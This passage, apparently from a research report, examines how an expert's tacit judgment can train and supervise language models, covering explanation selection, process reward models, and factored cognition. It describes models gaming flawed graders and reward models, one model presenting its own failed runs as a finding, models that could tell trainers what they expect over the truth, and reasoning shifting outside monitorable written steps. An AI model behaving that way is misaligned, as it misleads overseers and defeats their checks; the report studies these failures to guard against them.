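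Δ = Σ P_solver(y) log₂ [P_model(y | situation, explanation) / P_model(y | situation)],

summed over the possible moves y. Suppose the solver folds 75 per cent of the time and the model, left to itself, gives folding and calling 50 per cent each. An explanation that moves the model to 70 and 30 scores 0.18 bits. One that moves it to 95 and 5 scores −0.14 bits, because it makes the model far too sure of folding. The researchers kept up to two explanations with the highest positive scores, trained the model to write them followed by the solver's exact probabilities, and repeated the process for three rounds.

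The researchers compared LeAct with two other methods. Direct imitation trains the model on the solver's probabilities without any reasoning. Expert iteration has the model reason its way to its own choice and keeps the attempts whose choices come closest to the solver's. In a tiny version of poker with about 4,000 situations, the model could more or less memorise the solver's strategy, and direct imitation was enough. In a version with about 80,000 situations, a perfect opponent could win 5.4 times as much from the model trained by expert iteration as from the one trained with LeAct.

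The next table shows how far each model's probabilities were from the expert's in situations it had not trained on, so lower is better. In Leduc, the smaller game, the researchers trained the models on half of the card ranks and tested them on the rest. Flop Hold'em has about a billion situations.

| Training method | Flop Hold'em, new situations | Leduc, new card ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Direct imitation | 0.0145 | 2.110 |
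| Expert iteration | 0.0053 | 2.071 |
| LeAct | 0.0019 | 0.716 |

LeAct's advantage disappeared when the researchers chose among the explanations at random, so the selection matters. But LeAct's result on card ranks it hadn't trained on was about 19 times worse than when it had trained on every rank. A model that had learned why the solver plays a six and an eight as it does should have played a seven better.

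LeAct also still needed the solver's decisions. In one comparison, the researchers selected explanations as LeAct does but trained the model to finish with its own choice instead of the solver's. The amount a perfect opponent could win from the model rose from 0.16 to 1.06, which was worse than the 0.44 for ordinary expert iteration.

Yang and colleagues also tested LeAct on a simulated robot that stacks cubes, using successful attempts by larger language models as the expert moves. On 20 tasks that those larger models had never fully solved, the model trained with LeAct placed 58 per cent of the cubes correctly, compared with 48 per cent before this training and 40 per cent when trained by direct imitation.

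A laboratory could adapt LeAct's test to the editor's reasons by keeping only those that help a model predict her verdicts, but it would need to make the test harder. LeAct scores an explanation on the same situation it was written for, so an explanation can pass by revealing the answer. The researchers checked that explanations quoting the solver's probabilities did not score higher, but "this hand is too weak to call" reveals the answer without any numbers. If the editor says that the stress falls on the wrong word, the laboratory should test whether her remark improves the model's verdicts on other sentences. This would also directly test whether the reason is reusable.

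Collecting enough verdicts would be harder. The Flop Hold'em model trained on about 80,000 situations, each with the solver's full probabilities. At one a minute, the editor would need more than 1,300 hours to judge that many passages, and she would give only a yes or no for each.

### How well current models judge

Some recent models exercise judgment very well when they can measure their results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested one part of research taste, the ability to design good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. It gave the models fixed problems, so it did not test the ability to pick interesting ones, which the paper also counts as taste. Each model worked on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing data for training a language model. The model decided which experiments to run, and a second model, the same in every run, wrote the code,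 which separated judgment from programming skill. Twenty-four experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and the researchers used the best human attempt as the standard.

Claude Opus 5.5 reached comparable scores 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), measured by the computing time its experiments used. Its average run cost $282, against $9,123 for an expert's, including salary. This is strong evidence of practical judgment because the score was based on how well the resulting systems worked rather than on other researchers' opinions of the experiments.

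The experts were better than the models at deciding whether a result meant anything. In the runs Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much scores varied by chance and then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. Jaffe and Sherburn also used a model to look for newly invented components, and it found none in the 540 official model submissions it classified or in the experts' submissions, so the problems may not have needed one.

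The models also relied on having a score to aim at. When the researchers hid the scoring method and the data used to check progress for four problems, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts', and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. The drops could be due to chance with so few problems, and the experts had not faced the harder version. But an editor's work is much more like the version without a score.

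Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on tasks from its own work, using the standards it applies to employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported that the best two models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. The models did worse on tasks that involved judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even after seeing many examples of Epoch's graphic style. In another task, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22 per cent of its runs returned nothing, and it presented these failures as an important finding.

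Newer models also fell short of the employee standard. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found in November that none of six models met it, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top Epoch's index of general ability.

The two tests are compatible, because a model in TasteVal can try something, see the score and try again, while much of Epoch's work has to satisfy standards that nobody has fully written down. Neither test shows where a model's judgment came from, because companies train these models in several ways at once and the tests measure only the combined effect. To compare reasons with decisions, a laboratory could train one copy of a model on an expert's reasons and another on the same expert's decisions, using the same amount of the expert's time for each. Zou and Xu get 10 to 20 traces from an hour of dialogue. If the editor needed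 30 seconds for each verdict, she could provide 120 in an hour.

### What verdicts leave open

However many verdicts the laboratory collects, several different rules may fit them. Suppose the expert accepts a passage when cue a holds along with b or c, but the laboratory only shows her passages where b and c both hold or both fail. Her verdicts then fit "a and b", "a and c" and "all three" as well as they fit the true rule. The rules disagree only when a holds with just b or with just c. "All three" gets both of these cases wrong, and "a and b" gets one wrong. More passages like the ones she has already seen can't show which rule is right, but her verdicts on the two missing cases would. So would a remark from her that either b or c is enough. Even incomplete reasons are useful, because they suggest which cases to show her next.

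Training on verdicts also copies any consistent bias in them. Goldberg's formulas removed the psychologists' random slips, but if a psychologist always gave one score too much weight, the formula did too. In the early 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London screened applicants with a program designed to reproduce its selectors' decisions. It agreed with them at least 90 per cent of the time, which made it look successful. Stella Lowry and Gordon Macpherson reported in *A Blot on the Profession* (1988) that it also marked down women and applicants with non-European names, much as the selectors had been doing. The program's penalties were at least listed as numbers that people could read, but a language model trained on the same decisions would have no such list.

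Rare cases cause a different problem. If a kind of passage turns up once in a thousand, 1,000 randomly chosen verdicts have a 37 per cent chance of including no example of it, and the laboratory would need about 10,000 to expect ten. Professional chick sexers spent years learning the rare types because they seldom came up. The editor can sometimes cover such a case in one sentence, for instance by warning that a clumsy phrase must stay if a character quotes it later, even if she never had to make that decision while the laboratory was recording her.

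## What the losses mean for supervising models

A laboratory can use the editor's warning about the clumsy phrase to teach a model, or to supervise one by checking its writing against the warning and rewarding whatever passes. An incomplete reason tends to do more harm in supervision. A model that learns from the reason can still draw on everything else it has read, but a reward pushes the model towards anything the reason fails to rule out.

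### Grading each step

Process supervision means rewarding or correcting a model's individual reasoning steps, not only its final answer. In the simplest version, people read a model's solution to a problem and label each step correct, incorrect or neutral. Engineers then train a second model, the process reward model, to predict these labels. Leaving neutral steps aside, let cₜ be 1 if people labelled step t correct and 0 if they labelled it incorrect, and let rₜ be the probability of "correct" that the reward model gives. Training minimises

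−Σ [cₜ log₂ rₜ + (1 − cₜ) log₂ (1 − rₜ)].

Suppose people accept the first two steps of a solution and reject the third, while the reward model gives the three steps probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 of being correct. The penalties are 0.15, 0.32 and 1.32 bits, so most of the correction comes from the third step, which the model had rated more likely correct than not. After training on enough of these judgments, the model can score steps that nobody has read. Engineers use the scores to pick the best of many attempts or as rewards in further training.

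In 2023 researchers at OpenAI released 800,000 labels for individual steps in mathematical solutions. They used a reward model trained on such labels to choose among attempted solutions to a sample of competition problems. The chosen solutions were correct for 78 per cent of the problems, significantly more than with a reward model trained only on final answers.

Step labels can carry some tacit knowledge. Suppose a model reasons that a sentence is clear, that clear sentences help the reader, and that the sentence should therefore stay. An editor can mark the last step wrong without being able to explain why. But she can label only the steps the model has written. If the problem is the sentence's rhythm and no step mentions rhythm, she can mark only the conclusion wrong, and the reward model has to learn that rhythm matters from many such labels, as it would from her verdicts.

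Another limit, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is that a label shows whether a step is correct, not whether the model is on the right path. A model could earn full marks for a series of true remarks about a sentence's grammar without identifying what is wrong with the sentence. Many datasets also record only where the first mistake occurs because, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) explains, it may be unclear what "correct" means for the steps after it. Recording only the first mistake suits a proof, where each line depends on earlier ones. But an editor's remarks on pace, voice and tone don't depend on each other in this way, so she may be wrong about the pace and right about the voice.

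Human labels are expensive, so much recent work tries to avoid them. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a common method, in which a model finishes the solution many times from a given step and the step is scored by how often those attempts reach the right answer. If six of eight attempts succeed, the step scores 0.75. The survey notes that human labels have the advantage of not making the reward model depend on how one particular model finishes solutions. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also describes methods that check steps with formal proof tools, and others that ask a person only when the automatic labels are uncertain.

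Nearly all these methods depend on having something definite to check. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that even for AI agents that carry out tasks, the correctness of a single action isn't clear-cut, so researchers estimate it from the task's eventual outcome. An editor's judgment of a sentence can't be checked against a proof or an agreed outcome, so the laboratory would still need her labels. The same paper objects that a process reward model is itself a learned judge, which other models can exploit and people can't easily inspect. It proposes replacing that model with fixed checks run by a program. This is attractive for code, but for prose someone would have to write the checks, and they could cover only what the editor had managed to say.

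### When a model learns to satisfy a partial rule

The three-cue expert accepts a passage when cue a holds along with b or c, and the written rule "accept if a holds" agrees with her in seven of eight equally likely cases. If a laboratory rewards a model for writing passages that satisfy this rule, the model will learn to write only passages where a holds. The reward doesn't depend on b or c, so the model will also be rewarded for passages that have neither, which the expert would reject.

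| How often b and c each hold in the model's passages | Passages the written rule accepts | Passages the expert accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 100% | 75% |
| A quarter of the time | 100% | 44% |
| A tenth of the time | 100% | 19% |
| Never | 100% | 0% |

The first row is an improvement. If the model's passages were originally spread evenly over the eight cases, the expert would have accepted three in eight, and she now accepts six in eight. Optimising a partial rule can help a lot as long as training changes nothing else. Engineers often add a penalty for departing from the original model, which helps limit other changes. If the reward depends only on a, the ideal result of such a penalty is a model that produces more passages satisfying a, and among those passages, b and c are satisfied exactly as often as before.

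The cues can compete. The clearest version of a sentence may drop the narrator's way of talking and stop the scene to explain something. The model then improves on a by giving up b and c, and nothing in the reward discourages this. In the last row, the model writes only passages where a holds alone, and the expert rejects them all. The figure of seven in eight is still true of ordinary passages, but it doesn't apply to what the model now writes.

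The worst case depends on how far training shifts the model's output. If no kind of passage becomes more than k times as common, the share of passages that the rule wrongly accepts can increase by at most a factor of k. In the example, that share starts at one in eight. Doubling it gives one in four, as in the first row, and multiplying it by eight means the rule wrongly accepts every passage.

A much more accurate rule can still fail under this kind of pressure. Suppose a grader badly misjudges only 1 per cent of passages, but gives those its highest scores. If the laboratory has the model write 128 versions and keeps the top scorer, the chance that at least one version is a misjudged passage is 1 − 0.99¹²⁸, or about 72 per cent, and whenever that happens, a misjudged passage is kept. This is a worst case, because the passages a grader misjudges may not get its highest scores. But training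 with rewards steers the model towards passages that the grader scores too highly, so it would be unwise to assume that they are harmless.

There is good evidence that models exploit such flaws. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that models optimised directly on a process reward model's scores can raise those scores without reasoning any better, and warns against naively using them as the main reward. The medical model described earlier, whose coverage rose while its appropriateness halved, had much the same problem with a rubric. Yet the same kind of training improved a model's writing. An average rate of agreement can therefore make a partial rule look much safer than it is, but whether the rule does damage depends on whether what it leaves out competes with what it rewards.

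### Reasons that someone can dispute

People can also look for flaws in a written rule by reading it, an advantage that agreement rates don't measure. Anyone who reads "accept if a holds" can ask about a passage that meets this condition but has no other merit, and may find the flaw before training begins. A grader trained on the editor's verdicts might match her in 95 of 100 ordinary cases, and so capture more of her judgment, but people can find the other five only by testing it. A grader that uses the written rule could therefore be safer despite being less accurate, if people look hard for its gaps and repair them.

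This advantage mostly disappears when the laboratory uses the reasons for fine-tuning instead of grading. People can read the traces, but the trained model is as hard to inspect as one trained on verdicts, and its explanations may not help much. Zou and Xu observe that a model can fluently explain why a psychological passage is profound while the probabilities it gives to possible continuations don't reflect how psychologically realistic they are. They make this point against rubrics, but it applies equally to a model trained on their own traces, which might learn to imitate Xu's explanations without acquiring his judgment.

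Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that people should sometimes trust judgment that nobody can spell out. He compares it with AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. Part of AlphaGo searches through possible moves, producing sequences of board positions that anyone can follow. The other part is a neural network that estimates how promising a position is, based on a huge number of past games, but cannot produce reasons for its estimates. Someone who insisted on reasons could have the program produce a few sample continuations that supported the estimate. These might be convincing, but they would give only a very superficial idea of why the network rated the position as it did.

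Kulveit thinks that much human expertise works the same way, and that demanding reasons for it does harm in several ways. It encourages people to make up arguments for conclusions they reached by other means. It can weaken their judgment, as it would weaken a Go master's if he had to play whichever moves he could best justify. Perhaps worst, someone may refute the made-up argument and persuade the expert to abandon a sound conclusion that never depended on it. In one of his examples, a person senses that a colleague won't benefit from a new system for organising work. Pressed for a reason, he cites research he saw discussed on Twitter, learns that it is weak, and gives in. Kulveit would rather the person admitted that he couldn't explain the feeling, and said what experience it came from and how often similar feelings had proved right.

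This is good advice for an elicitor. If the editor's stated reason turns out to be wrong, the laboratory should drop the reason but keep the verdict until it has tested the verdict separately. But a track record is only as reliable as the feedback behind it. Kulveit's imaginary adviser says that his hunches about failure proved right more than half the time. That is impressive if nine in ten people succeed with such systems, but little better than tossing a coin if half of them fail. An editor may have no record beyond her colleagues' agreement, and they may share her blind spots.

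The opposing argument is that people have no way to object to a judgment that isn't explained. The selectors at St George's could have defended their decisions as experience, but the program's explicit penalties let people see what the selectors had been doing. Professional training doesn't guarantee good judgment either, as Goldberg's study of psychologists showed. Kulveit himself thinks society would benefit from somewhat more transparent reasoning, but he objects to treating a good explanation as the test of a good judgment.

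The case for demanding reasons is even stronger when the judge is a model. An editor who can't explain a verdict is usually at least trying to improve the book, but a model's unexplained preference might come from skill or from a flaw in the reward it was trained on. Its verdicts on ordinary cases might look the same either way.

### Information that nobody can check

Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, described a more general version of this problem using the idea of inaccessible information. Information is accessible if people can check it directly, or if a model trained on things they can check also turns out to output it correctly. For example, what Alice will say next is accessible because someone can wait and see, but her thoughts may be inaccessible even if a model has to represent them in some form to predict her words well.

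The editor's verdicts are accessible in this sense because the laboratory can ask her for them, but most of her real reasons are not. If the laboratory trains a model to state those reasons, it can reward only statements that seem plausible and fit her verdicts. Christiano worries that such training doesn't distinguish a model that reports what it has worked out from one that gives the answer its trainers will find most believable.

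Suppose a laboratory asks 100 questions, can check 80 of the answers, and rewards whatever sounds right for the other 20. If the truth sounds wrong in five of those 20, a model that is always truthful earns 95 rewards, while one that tells the trainers what they expect earns all 100. Better training would then favour the second model. The students who misjudged the effect of the crib passage show how easily this could happen with reasons for literary judgments.

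Christiano fears that this could become dangerous as well as inconvenient. He imagines that a company run entirely on easy-to-check measurements would use up everything it couldn't measure, including its customers' goodwill and the quality of its code. If AI systems can use information that people can't extract from them, people who rely on what they can check may lose out to systems pursuing some simpler, checkable goal.

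Christiano presents the argument as informal and thinks there is a reasonable chance that someone will find a way around it. For expert judgment, testing the editor's stated reasons on rewritten sentences is already a partial way around it. Each test reveals a little more of her reasoning. This works because she is available to judge new sentences and judges them in much the same way whether or not she is being tested. Christiano's argument is more troubling for models that have learned enough about their training to recognise a test.

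### Splitting judgment into small steps

Some researchers hoped to avoid the problem by building AI systems entirely out of reasoning that people could read. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, called this approach factored cognition. Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought explained in 2018 that a person would spend perhaps 15 minutes on a question, writing notes and passing smaller questions on to others. Each of them would see only their own question, and could divide it again. A machine-learning system would then learn to imitate the individual steps, so that it could eventually work through trees of questions far too large for people. The approach was attractive because a bad result could come about only through a series of steps that people had endorsed.

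Stuhlmüller accepted that making thought explicit would change it. He wanted only a way of reasoning that people would approve of and that worked as well, so the plan did not require anyone to record how experts actually think. But it did assume that difficult thinking can be split into small, self-contained pieces. He expected the most trouble with concepts that people build up over a long time, such as those a student needs for a problem halfway through a mathematics textbook. An editor's ear for prose, which may have taken 20 years to develop, seems at least as hard to replace with a collection of 15-minute tasks.

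In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans describe an early experiment in which 103 programmers took turns working on mathematical programming problems. Each had ten minutes before passing the notes and code to someone who had not seen the problem. One programmer alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relay teams started 40 problems, spent an average of 72 minutes on each, and solved four. In the longest chain, 41 people worked on one problem and none of them corrected a mistake in one line of the code, probably because ten minutes was too short to understand the whole program and find the mistake.

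Goldhaber and Evans are careful not to conclude much from this. The players had little practice, the work was spread unevenly over the problems, and there was no proper comparison with people working alone. Players could also read the whole problem, so the experiment did not strictly test splitting it up. One player later recalled making the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear, separate task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. That is encouraging for work that divides naturally, although someone must first work out where to divide it.

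Ought's next experiment (Ought, 2020) was much closer to an editor's work. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film takes a progressive view of relations between the sexes. Whether or not the claim was true, the expert then argued for it using smaller claims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations against it. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. A claim passed only if every step passed.

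| What the judges had to go on | True claims accepted | False claims rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 26 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 24 of 26 | 65% |
| Smaller claims, each with quotations | 10 of 24 | 24 of 25 | 69% |

The method was good at rejecting false claims but also rejected most of the true ones. Even these results make the method look better than it is, because the researchers chose the thresholds afterwards, separately for each row. With other thresholds, accuracy for the most detailed arguments fell as low as 55 per cent. The judges also often disagreed widely about the same step, and it is unclear whether the extra level of smaller claims helped.

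The difficulty arises partly because errors build up when every step has to pass. The most detailed arguments had 4.2 steps on average. If the judges approved each sound step 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, they would approve a whole argument about 39 per cent of the time, close to the 42 per cent that Ought found. The research group EleutherAI found a similar pattern when it tested GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on nested sums worked out one step at a time. Accuracy fell from 66 to 39 to 17 per cent as the nesting went from one level to three. Working in steps was still far better than answering directly, which succeeded less than 2 per cent of the time at three levels. Current models make far fewer arithmetic errors, but the chance of failure still grows with each step in any long chain where every step has to be right.

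The mistakes that Ought examined by hand are more relevant to tacit judgment. In one case, the false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats". Anyone who read the whole review could tell that the critic was mocking immature adults, but the evidence was scattered over thousands of characters, and the opposing expert could quote only about 200 at a time. Most of the arguments that judges wrongly accepted lacked some key evidence, and the judges didn't notice. A quotation can't show that something is absent from a review. People who label the steps of a model's reasoning face a similar problem, because they can't label a consideration that the model never wrote down.

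True claims failed for a related reason. One reviewer praised a film by describing a woman's run of small humiliations. The paragraph as a whole was clearly favourable, though no single sentence showed much about the film's quality. An editor who says a paragraph doesn't work as a whole is making the same kind of judgment. Ought suggested that larger arguments would leave room for such nuances. They may, but they also have more steps that can fail.

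*Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) announced these results at a time when Ought hoped to go on to deeper arguments and longer texts. The researcher Wei Dai later commented that the experiments did not seem very conclusive and that he couldn't find any further updates. The experiments give little support to the assumption that expert thought can be split up, and the failures were worst where meaning depended on the whole text. They don't prove that it can't be split up, since the arguments were small and the judges were not trained.

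### What models can't explain to people

The same gap between judging and explaining may exist in models. In *When Models Know More Than They Can Explain*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) tested how well models pass on their problem-solving knowledge to people. The 118 participants first discussed with a language model how to solve a problem, then carried out a solution without it. Models that did better on standard benchmarks tended to help people more, but not consistently, and some were clear exceptions. The researchers conclude that passing on knowledge is a separate ability, which developers would have to train for deliberately.

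This conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment measured how much people benefited, not whether a model's explanations matched how it reached its answers, which matters more for supervision. A model's explanations could teach people very well and still have nothing to do with its own processing, just as a good chess coach might explain a move he had found by instinct.

Models may also come to need written reasoning less. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found, in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, that models are better at reasoning without written steps when the underlying model is better at predicting text, and after some changes to its architecture. If more of the reasoning happens outside the written steps, process supervision grades less of it. A model could write steps that match the editor's reasons but reach its verdict in some other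 way. Rewarding those steps would then improve the explanation but might leave the judgment unchanged.

### Testing the rule on what the model writes

A laboratory that supervises a model with expert reasons can take some precautions, most of which cost little compared with the training. It should keep the list of what the traces leave out and use it to decide what to watch, because without the list nobody would have a particular reason to check for those losses. If the list includes judgments of rhythm that the editor couldn't explain, she can read a mix of passages that the model wrote before and after training, without knowing which are which, and mark those with a faulty rhythm. A rise from 10 in 100 before training to 30 in 100 after would suggest that training had improved something the reward did count at the expense of rhythm.

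The laboratory should also set aside some of the editor's verdicts and never train on them or use them as rewards. Verdicts on ordinary passages are useful for checking the written rule at the start, but not for finding out how it will fail later. In the three-cue example, agreement on 800 ordinary passages would be around 87.5 per cent however the model had changed. Twenty verdicts on passages the model had just written would be enough to detect the problem, because by the second row of the table the expert would already reject about 11 of them.

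New verdicts are therefore most valuable for the kinds of output the model produces most often, and the laboratory needs to collect them repeatedly because these change during training. It could have the editor judge 50 highly rewarded passages after each stage and stop training if her acceptance rate starts to fall while the reward keeps rising. Even if she accepts all 50, up to about 6 per cent of such passages could plausibly be bad. That would be acceptable for most fiction but might not be for medical advice.

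To save her time, the laboratory could score the same passages with the written rule and with a separate model trained on her verdicts, then send her mainly those where the results differ. Passages that satisfy the rule but that the model rejects are likely to include the cases where a holds alone. She should also see a random sample of the passages that pass both checks, because both may have the same gap, especially if her reasons and verdicts came from the same few months of work.

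Process supervision also provides a useful signal when the editor approves every step of a model's reasoning about a passage but rejects the conclusion. It is better to keep such a case than to discard it as inconsistent, because it shows that she relies on something that appears in none of the steps, and it gives the elicitor a specific passage to ask her about. If she can name the missing consideration, the laboratory can add it to the written rule and test the new version on the model's next outputs. If she can't, her verdict can still go into the training data for the other grader.
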